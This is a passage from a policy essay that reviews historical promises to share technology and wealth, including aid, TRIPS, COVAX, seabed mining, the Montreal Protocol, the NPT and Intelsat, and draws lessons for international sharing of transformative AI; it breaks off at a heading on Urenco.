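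Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7% of the total and less than in 2022.

Recipients also find out late whether donors have paid. The OECD confirmed in May 2024 that donors had met the goal in 2022, and it will not have data for 2025, the last year of the promise, before 2027. A country that slowed its own climate efforts in response to a default would be reacting two years late. In an AI race, a leader could go from needing other countries to ignoring them in less than two years.

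In 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and called on everyone to help raise the total to $1.3 trillion. eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* notes that developing countries still consider $300 billion too little. The new wording is looser than the old because developed countries can take the lead without being responsible for the whole amount.

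### Technology in exchange for patents

All members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted an agreement called TRIPS, in force since 1995, which requires them to protect patents and other intellectual property. Developing countries, which own few patents, saw technology transfer as part of what they would get in return. Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage the transfer of technology to the least developed members. That group includes Uganda and Tanzania but not their neighbour Kenya.

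This is a legal duty, unlike the aid target, but the agreement does not define technology transfer or a developed country, and sets no minimum for the incentives. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, examined every report developed countries submitted on this duty from 1999 to 2007. Of the 292 programmes they reported, only 64 (22%) both targeted the least developed WTO members and involved some transfer of technology, even under Moon's broad definition, which included scholarships and support for schools.

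Some of the reports had little to do with the duty. Spain listed a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, although none of the countries the duty is meant to help are there. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its ordinary aid helped countries take advantage of it. Only Sweden said it had started a programme because of the article. Moon's evidence does not show how much technology reached poor countries, because governments described their own programmes and private companies may have transferred more. But governments had reason to exaggerate, so the true figure for their programmes is unlikely to be higher than 22%.

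*Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011), an updated analysis, still found little evidence that the article had led donors to offer significant incentives beyond what they would have offered anyway. *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology* (Watal and Caminero, 2017) reviewed reports up to 2016 and described continuing disagreement over what "transfer of technology" and "incentives" mean. The LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed members, was still asking developed countries to report only the incentives meant for those members.

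The two halves of the bargain differ most in how members can enforce them. The United States complained to the WTO in 1996 that India was not protecting drug patents as TRIPS required, and won. No least developed country had brought a complaint under Article 66.2 when Moon wrote, and she doubted that one would succeed, because the article's wording is vague. Members were also supposed to review the whole agreement regularly, but *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026) says they have never done so.

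The least developed countries have received little, but they have not yet had to meet most of their own obligations under TRIPS. Other members have repeatedly extended the deadline, which is now 2034.

### Vaccines in a shortage

COVAX was an international scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them fairly between rich and poor countries. Its organisers, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the World Health Organization, aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021. In September they cut their forecast to 1.425 billion, and by mid-November COVAX had delivered just over 500 million, according to Medical Xpress' *Covax hits 500 mn COVID-19 vaccine dose deliveries* (2021). Gavi's *Annual Progress Report 2021* (2022) gives the year's total as 946.6 million doses, 47% of the goal. Nearly half of those arrived in the last six weeks of the year.

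COVAX's main problem was a shortage of doses, not of money. Gavi had raised more than $10 billion and had firm contracts for 2.1 billion doses, but manufacturers made only about 600 million of them available in 2021. Richer countries had signed their own contracts and were ahead in the queue. India, home to the manufacturer that COVAX relied on most, restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened. Gavi blames export bans and hoarding for the shortage.

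COVAX still supplied 82% of the doses that low-income countries received, and began vaccinating people in poorer countries 39 days after the first vaccination in a rich one. The organisers set the goal of two billion doses, so no single government broke a promise when COVAX missed it. But governments that had endorsed fair distribution put their own citizens first when there weren't enough doses. The same could happen with AI compute. A leader can easily promise access to spare chips, but it may want every chip for itself during a race or a war. Even a recipient with money and a signed contract could then be served last.

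### The deep seabed: sharing gains that did not yet exist

The closest precedent for promises about transformative AI is the negotiation over deep-sea mining that began in the 1970s. Potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and many lie beyond any country's waters. People expected mining them to become very profitable, but only a few industrial countries had companies that might be able to do it. Governments therefore negotiated over how to share the wealth before anyone had produced it, but when they already knew who was likely to have the technology.

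Developing countries had a large majority in the negotiations and got much of what they wanted. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed's minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and set up an International Seabed Authority to manage them. The Authority would have its own mining company, called the Enterprise, which was meant to work like this:

- A company applying to mine would propose an area large enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or developing countries.
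- Member states would fund the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees.
- Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. Developing countries planning to mine a reserved area could benefit from a similar duty.

Much of this would be called power sharing in discussions of AI. Besides royalties, developing countries would have gained the means to mine for themselves and a large say over everyone else's mining.

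President Reagan refused to sign the convention. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) sets out the American objections. The administration saw the technology duty as a burden on companies, a threat to their intellectual property, and a bad precedent. It also complained that an assembly with one vote per country would make policy, that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the smaller council, and that other countries could amend the rules without American consent. Most other industrial countries signed the convention but put off ratifying it, so it did not bind them.

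Developing countries had hoped to use the rest of the convention as leverage, because it covered matters the United States cared about, such as its navy's right to pass through straits. Countries were supposed to accept all of the convention or none of it. But in 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the rules on navigation as existing customary law. It could then claim the rights it wanted without having to share technology.

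By 1990 commercial mining looked decades away and governments had become keener on free markets. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks to bring the industrial countries into the convention. The talks became urgent in 1993, when it was clear that the convention would soon come into force without most of those countries, leaving the Authority with hardly anyone to fund it or mine. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement on the seabed by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

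| Issue | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it can't buy it elsewhere | The duty "shall not apply"; the Enterprise must buy on the open market or find partners |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states must fund it | No state has to fund it |
| American seat on the council | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed if the United States joins |
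| Blocking council decisions | Needs a large minority of the council on most matters | Three countries can do it, if they belong to the same four-member group of major consumers, investors or exporters |
| Reserved areas | Yes | Yes, but the miner that gave one up gets the first chance to be the Enterprise's partner there |

The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* leaves governments with only a duty to cooperate if the Enterprise or a developing country cannot obtain mining technology, and any help must respect intellectual property. Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, a claim to a share of future revenue, and a fund for countries whose mines lose business to seabed mining. They can also block the council's decisions by voting as a group. But they lost most of what would have let them mine without the leaders' cooperation.

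The United States never agreed to the 1982 seabed mining deal, so it did not break a promise. Here the commitment problem took a different form, as the countries with the technology saw that they would lose an advantage under the deal and refused it in advance. This is also a reason to doubt the argument that companies might sign a windfall clause early because a distant obligation costs little. The gains from seabed mining were distant in 1982 too, but the United States could already tell that it would be on the giving side. The leading AI states and companies are in much the same position today.

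The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but even with these concessions the Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for companies to mine the international seabed under American law, outside the Authority's system. Nobody had yet begun commercial mining there.

### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

Governments have done much better at paying poorer countries to protect the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals used mainly in refrigeration and aerosols. China and India, which expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators, would not join without help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs developing countries would face. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, rising to $240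 million if China and India joined, which both did.

The 1990 terms gave recipients unusual protection:

- **Regular payment.** The parties agree on a new budget every three years, after an expert panel has estimated what developing countries will need.
- **Balanced votes.** Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.
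- **Linked duties.** The treaty states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they get. A country that receives too little can say so formally, and the other parties then have to consider what to do before they treat it as breaking the rules.

The phase-out has removed about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and world production and use peaked in 2023. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 developing countries.

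Kenya uses too little of these chemicals to have won such terms alone. It benefits because the terms that attracted China and India apply to every developing country.

But the latest round of funding was disappointing. In 2023 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion for three years, the largest budget until then, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. During the negotiations in Kigali for the 2027 to 2029 budget, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported the expert panel's estimate that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate and nearly 30% below the previous budget.

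This does not break the treaty, because the parties decide the amount each time. It will test how much leverage the recipients have. Most developing countries have to cut their use of HFCs by 10% in 2029, and they could argue that this budget is too small for them to do it. That argument should bring in more money if donors care enough about HFCs. Otherwise, recipients will go without the money, though they will be protected from blame for missing the target because the treaty links compliance to payment.

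### Comparing the six promises

| Promise | Donors' own interest | Clear number | Recipients' votes | What recipients could withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Influence abroad | Yes | None over the amount | Little | 0.26% in 2025 against 0.7% |
| Climate finance | Lower emissions abroad | Yes, but not what counts | None over each donor's payments | Emission cuts, mainly by large countries | Two years late |
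| TRIPS technology | Little | No | Can block new rules but not compel payment | Patent protection, at the risk of trade penalties | Little extra effort |
| COVAX | Slower spread of the virus | Yes | Little say over exports | Nothing | 47% by the deadline |
| Seabed technology | None | No | A majority in 1982 | Agreement to mining rules | Leaders refused; duty removed |
| Multilateral Fund | Protection from ultraviolet light | Yes, reset every three years | Half | Their own phase-out | Targets mostly met; budget cut in 2026 |

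As the aid target shows, countries can break a promise that has a clear number, but the number lets people measure the shortfall, which nobody can do properly for Article 66.2.

Donors' self-interest helped only when they could not protect themselves first. Rich countries had good reason to slow the spread of Covid-19 abroad, but an even stronger reason to vaccinate their own people first. Ozone-depleting chemicals spread around the world wherever people release them. No country could protect its own part of the ozone layer first, so donors could get the benefit only by paying others to stop releasing the chemicals.

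The United States stayed out of the original seabed regime partly because developing countries held a majority of the votes. On the Multilateral Fund's committee, by contrast, donor and developing countries can block each other, and donors have accepted this for more than 30 years. Similarly, a leading AI state is more likely to join a body in which it shares a veto than one in which others can outvote it.

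The Multilateral Fund's recipients had the most leverage, because a large country that kept using the chemicals could undo much of what the donors had achieved. In Stafford and Trager's model, a state far behind in AI could have similar leverage if its accidents were dangerous enough. If AI safety required every country to show restraint, countries behind in AI could ask for a similar fund, at least until the leader could stop dangerous projects abroad by itself.

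Six cases are too few to establish which of these features matters. The successful case differs from the others in many ways, including cost. The fund has never cost more than about $330 million a year, roughly a 300th of the climate goal, so donors may have paid mainly because it was cheap. Industry also found good substitutes for the chemicals sooner than many people had expected. It is also easy to choose cases after the fact that fit a theory, and a different selection might support another one.

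At least one important case does not fit this pattern. In 2003 President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years to fight HIV, mostly in Africa. The recipients had no vote over the money and almost nothing they could withhold in return, yet Congress provided more than he had promised.

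## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology

Nuclear technology has more in common with AI than vaccines or climate finance do. Much of the knowledge is used for both power stations and bombs, and a few states had it well before everyone else. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, those states promised to share the peaceful uses if others gave up the weapons.

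### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

An earlier American promise to share nuclear technology lasted less than two years. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, and in September 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments chose to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and in 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, banned the sharing of nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States restored close cooperation in 1958, the year after Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb.

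By then, American policy on peaceful technology had changed too. In December 1953, four years after the first Soviet test, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the United Nations. States with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Brown's *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* describes the agency's aim as improving security by giving countries less reason to seek weapons.

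The agency never became the large store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply other countries directly, which gave them more influence. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1974 US government study that listed "dependence on external supply" as one way commercial cooperation would help Washington influence foreign nuclear programmes.

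### What each side agreed to

| Article | Who has the duty | What they agreed | How anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Never to make or acquire them | IAEA inspection |
| III | The same states | To let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities | Each signs a detailed agreement by a fixed deadline |
| IV | All parties, especially those able to help | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear technology and facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of it | No amount, date or judge |
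| VI | All parties, but mainly the armed ones | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | No date or judge |

The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* shows that their duties are much harder to check than those of the states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium, but nobody can measure how far a government has fallen short of "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

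The treaty's drafters were most specific about a benefit that turned out to be worthless. Article V let states without nuclear weapons obtain nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs. No nuclear-armed state ever supplied one to another country under the treaty. People drafting a promise to share AI could just as easily set detailed terms for a benefit that proves worthless.

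Any party can withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty's original term was 25 years. When that term ended in 1995, a majority of the parties could have extended the treaty for a fixed period and then asked for more technology or disarmament before the next renewal. They instead extended it indefinitely and gave up that leverage.

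### Why unarmed states accepted

By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed on a draft treaty that banned transfers of nuclear weapons but offered other countries little in return. Many refused to accept it, including some that a 1958 US intelligence estimate had listed as able to build a bomb within a decade. Stafford and Trager's case study of the treaty describes how the superpowers then revised the draft to protect civilian nuclear work and promise help with it. The General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

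They see this as the Goldilocks effect from their model of an AI race. The armed states made concessions because several other countries could soon have had their own bombs. Most unarmed states were far enough from a bomb that they valued help with nuclear energy more than the option of building one.

The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind. He argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to help states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning over states without nuclear weapons. Both claims can be true, since Washington may have needed to promise help without intending to provide much. That would explain why Article IV is so vague.

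The promise of technology is also hard to separate from countries' other reasons for joining the treaty. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but West Germany and Japan, for example, had American military protection. Others did not want a bomb, or mainly wanted to stop their neighbours from getting one.

### Paying for technical cooperation

The IAEA helps poorer countries through its technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and provides equipment and expert advice. Most of this help has little to do with power stations. In the 1990s, for example, the agency helped rid Zanzibar's main island of tsetse flies, which spread disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilised by radiation.

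Governments pay for the programme mainly through voluntary contributions. In 2019 they set a target of about €86 million and paid more than 90% of it. They came much closer to this target than to the aid target of 0.7% of national income, but the sum comes to only about €600,000 for each of the roughly 145 countries and territories that received help. The agency's inspections cost around €140 million a year, and members' compulsory dues cover most of that. The armed states therefore secured more reliable funding for the part of the bargain they cared about most.

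Donors can pay extra for projects they like. In 2010 the United States pledged $50 million over five years in this way. Other projects pass the agency's review and then wait for a donor. In *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked for a higher target and for "sustainable and predictable financing" of these unfunded projects.

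Few countries have nuclear power. Miller counted 31 with working programmes in 2017, although nearly every state has joined the treaty. Suppliers sell reactors, sometimes with a loan. Russia lent Bangladesh most of the $12.65 billion cost of its first plant. Article IV gives Kenya a right to buy a reactor on similar terms, but no supplier has a duty to make it affordable.

### Conditions on what suppliers would sell

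In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Both countries had meant their help for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT. The main exporters responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for exports.

They were most careful about two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, slightly for most power stations and much more for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country that can do either can make the material for a weapon. In the 1970s, as Miller recounts, the United States opposed planned sales of these technologies to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in every case it stopped at least part of the sale or won stricter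 inspection.

The general conditions for exports also tightened. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

Under American cooperation agreements, a partner also generally needs US consent before it enriches or reprocesses material that the United States supplied. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and promised not to enrich or reprocess at all, terms that became known as the "Gold Standard". *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) places that agreement among a revival of proposals to limit the spread of fuel-making plants. In return, the Emirates got four South Korean reactors, which have since opened, and the right to ask for renegotiation if Washington gives another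 Middle Eastern country better terms. Japan, a close ally, has long-term American consent to reprocess.

Whether these controls broke the promise in Article IV depends on how one reads it. The Non-Aligned Movement says that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and claims that every state has a right to make its own nuclear fuel. The suppliers can point to Article I, which bars nuclear-armed states from helping anyone to acquire a bomb, and Article III, which requires exporters to insist on inspection. The Zangger Committee (2026), a group of exporters that works out which goods the inspection rule covers, calls the rule vital to keeping nuclear trade peaceful. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* adds that a country has a right to the benefits only if it keeps its own non-proliferation promises.

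That is a reasonable defence of refusing to sell a reprocessing plant to a country with a secret weapons programme, but not of what the suppliers did for India. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the rule on full inspection, although it had tested more bombs in 1998 and still had not joined the treaty. India could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia and a customer for its companies, and those interests outweighed the bargain that other states had kept.

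### A reserve of fuel in Kazakhstan

A country that agrees not to enrich uranium has to buy its fuel from a supplier that may cut it off. Miller found that only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Fear of a cut-off is a legitimate reason to want an enrichment plant, but a country that wants a bomb can also use it as an excuse.

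The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2019 in response to this fear. The American investor Warren Buffett had offered $50 million towards it in 2006 if governments contributed too, and they did. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A country can buy from it at the market price if a disruption has cut off its supply, it cannot find another seller, and it has complied with inspections. It does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium. The head of the IAEA decides whether a country meets these criteria, so a supplier that has cut it off cannot veto the sale.

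The IAEA owns the uranium in its Kazakhstan fuel bank and already has it in storage, which makes the bank more dependable than a supplier's promise. But the stock is small, and if ten large reactors lost their supply at once, all of it would keep them running for about four months. Another country would still have to turn the uranium into fuel rods, and the obvious routes out of Kazakhstan run through Russia or China. No country is known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody can say how it would work in a crisis.

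Developing countries have been wary of guarantees of nuclear fuel supply. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement urged caution over them and insisted that they respect "the principle of non-discrimination". Its members worry that a guarantee could become a reason to deny them uranium enrichment.

### Who got help, and did it spread the bomb?

Two studies by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analyse more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. The first, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), examines why suppliers chose to help some countries over others. Suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies tended to help other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little evidence that suppliers were rewarding good behaviour on non-proliferation. This fits the exemption for India, and it is discouraging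 for any country that hopes to earn access to AI by following the rules.

The second study, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), found that countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked for the same effect in the IAEA's own technical cooperation, and found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, meaning the production and handling of nuclear fuel.

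Statistics of this kind cannot easily show that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek nuclear training. And if suppliers favour the enemies of their enemies, they will often help countries that have dangerous neighbours and would be tempted by a bomb anyway.

Miller got a different result when he looked at power stations instead of agreements. Comparing countries year by year, he found that those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to get them once they had tried. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had already begun an energy programme, and only Argentina had a reactor in operation.

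He suggests two reasons. A country with power reactors attracts inspectors and spies, so a secret weapons programme is harder to hide. The country also depends on imported fuel, so sanctions hurt more. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation can hold back a developing country's ability to build a bomb. This might happen, for example, if scientists who train abroad stay there.

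These results are fairly easy to reconcile, because Fuhrmann counted all kinds of nuclear help and Miller counted only power stations. India, for example, got its plutonium from a research reactor. Training and research equipment give a country skills that a supplier cannot take back, while a power station makes it depend on new fuel every year or two. In the terms used for AI, the first kind of help shares some power and the second mostly shares benefits. The help most likely to spread the bomb therefore also did most to preserve the recipients' bargaining power.

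### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft had dropped an earlier draft's condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference's president then sought agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

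The attacks are also relevant to Article IV. A country that accepts inspection reveals a good deal about its facilities to outsiders, and it will be less willing to accept inspection if it thinks those outsiders may bomb the facilities. The Non-Aligned Movement called for a binding ban on such attacks. However, the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

Despite their quarrels, the five armed states worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons from the draft, cooperating better on this than they had on anything else. The last version called only for "constructive dialogue". By then New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired. Article VI has not been a complete failure, since the two countries have far fewer warheads than they had in the 1980s, but more than half a century after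 they signed the treaty there is still no date for disarmament.

BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked duties as separate. This benefits nuclear-armed states most, because states without nuclear weapons must then keep renouncing them however little technology or disarmament they get in return. The Montreal Protocol protects its recipients better because it explicitly links their duties to the help they receive.

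Most states without nuclear weapons would still have accepted the weak final draft, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026), which interprets this as a sign of real commitment to the treaty. It also suggests that these states have limited leverage, because one that left in protest would lose its nuclear suppliers, might provoke sanctions, and could frighten its neighbours into arming. North Korea, the only member to have announced its withdrawal, wanted a bomb more than better terms when it did so in 2003.

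### Does the bargain carry over to AI?

The NPT is a better precedent than Stafford and Trager's model for what might happen after a leader wins the AI race. In the model, the leader has no reason to share once it has transformative AI. The nuclear-armed states already had nuclear weapons in 1968, yet they have supplied civilian technology, under inspection, for more than fifty years. But several conditions helped them do so, and most of those conditions would be different with a single dominant AI leader.

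| Condition | In the nuclear case | If one actor is far ahead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers can keep the sensitive parts | They sold reactors and restricted enrichment | Still true: it can sell access and keep the weights |
| Rivals offer the same technology | American, Russian, French, Chinese and South Korean companies sell reactors | No rival has anything as good |
| Recipients could build the dangerous version | About 40 countries could | Few or none could catch up |
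| The supplier wants customers and friends | Sales brought money and influence | It needs both much less |

Some countries could turn to a rival supplier when the first one withdrew. A West German company abandoned Iran's first nuclear power station after the 1979 revolution, and Russia eventually finished it. But rivals could also agree to withhold technology. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, agreed on the NPT and on limits to nuclear exports because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep the most capable AI from everyone else, even while competing to sell less capable systems.

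The threat to build a bomb was also unusually strong, because a small arsenal can deter a large one. A country that can already destroy a few of its enemy's cities gains little from more weapons. Stafford and Trager expect each further advance in AI to remain worth having. A state two years behind in AI might have no defense against the leader's systems, whereas a state could be 20 years behind in nuclear weapons and still deter a superpower.

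The closest nuclear parallel to a lone AI leader is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain. This is a single short case, and Congress could override the wartime agreement unusually easily because it was secret. Britain regained American cooperation by building its own bomb, but a middle power far behind in AI might be unable to build a comparable system.

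## Joint ownership: Intelsat, Urenco, Eurodif and proposals for AI

A country that cannot build an AI system comparable to the leader's might instead own part of that system. Under joint ownership, the country holds shares, votes or equipment from the start. To exclude it, the leader has to take these away, which is harder to do quietly than failing to make a payment.

How well joint ownership protects a country depends on what the country holds. If Japan owned a tenth of an American AI developer, the US government could block its dividends, and its vote would count only while the people running the company respected the result. But if a tenth of the developer's chips were in Osaka, with a copy of the model's weights and engineers who could run it, Japan could keep using the AI after a quarrel unless the US government sent people to seize it.

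### Intelsat

The most encouraging precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for AI. In the early 1960s the United States led in satellite technology and was the only Western country that could launch the satellites. In August 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own the system together.

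Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million, and had votes in the same proportions. The United States had 61%, or $122 million of the cost, and Britain had the next largest share, 8.4%. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, was the American member and also managed the whole system.

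The voting rules gave the United States a veto but did not let it decide everything alone. With 61% of the votes, it could settle routine matters by itself, because those needed only a majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the budget or the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5%, or 73.5% in all. Canada, Australia and Japan had just 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed at least one European country. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it for good.

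Members could use inventions from the project without paying royalties, but only in equipment for Intelsat's own system. The rule did not cover rockets.

The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms in 1969, and everyone expected Europe's technology to be stronger by then. The United States could have stalled, since the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. It negotiated anyway, and the permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. Their text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

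| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, and newcomers could not push them below about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Could other members overrule the United States? | No | Yes, if all but three members of the board agreed |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Rival regional systems | Not allowed | Possible, after a review by the members |
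| Assembly with one vote per country | None | Yes, but with mainly advisory powers |

After 1973 each member's stake in Intelsat depended on how much it used the satellites. The American share kept falling as other countries used them more, and by 1996 it was 19%, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That was still the largest single holding.

Kenya joined Intelsat in 1971. Small members like Kenya gained far more as customers than as investors. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service, so Kenya's small telephone company paid no more per unit than a large American one. Intelsat earned $504 million in 2000, according to SpaceNews, so a minimum stake of 0.05% would have brought in about $250,000. Five small members from the same region could also share a seat on the board, however little they had invested.

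### Why the United States gave up control

An American company could have built a satellite system without foreign owners. The telephone company AT&T wanted to, but it would mainly have served the busy routes between rich countries. The US government wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed on them would have made bad propaganda. The government also needed their cooperation, because an international call required a ground station at each end and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave every country one vote.

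Communications satellites never offered the United States anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. They competed with undersea cables, and a monopoly on them would have brought profit and influence but not the power to ignore other countries. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leader will share ownership when it needs partners, but weak evidence of what a leader would do if it didn't need them.

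The United States was much less willing to share rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their communications satellite Symphonie in 1974, Washington agreed only on condition that they did not use it commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to build the Ariane rocket.

It also helped that both sides in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. Washington gave up later influence that it would probably have lost anyway, in exchange for control over the early decisions, which it cared about most. The allies could trust the promise to renegotiate because they expected to be stronger when the time came. An AI leader's partners may well be weaker when a similar promise falls due, so they would have less reason to trust it.

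Intelsat's joint ownership ended in 2001. According to GAO, new satellite companies had complained that Intelsat's treaty status and its owners' hold on national telephone markets gave it an unfair advantage. In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. All 144 member governments approved privatization that November, SpaceNews reported. Intelsat then transferred its satellites and money to a private company, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). A small treaty organisation remained to protect poorer countries that depended on the service.

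The owners received shares in the new company, so nothing was confiscated. But the United States, which held only about a fifth of the old organisation, could still force a change because Intelsat depended on American customers.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a much bolder offer of shared control in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the State Department, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards. Once these controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

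The Acheson-Lilienthal report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union objected to this and to the order of the steps. As *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes it, the Soviets would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that the United States would disarm eventually. They wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

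Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, so he might have refused any terms. But even a government that wanted a deal would have had reason to hesitate, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the end of the process and could have changed its mind at any point. A promise to put an AI company under joint ownership once it has built AGI would have the same defect.

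### Urenco: plants on several members' soil

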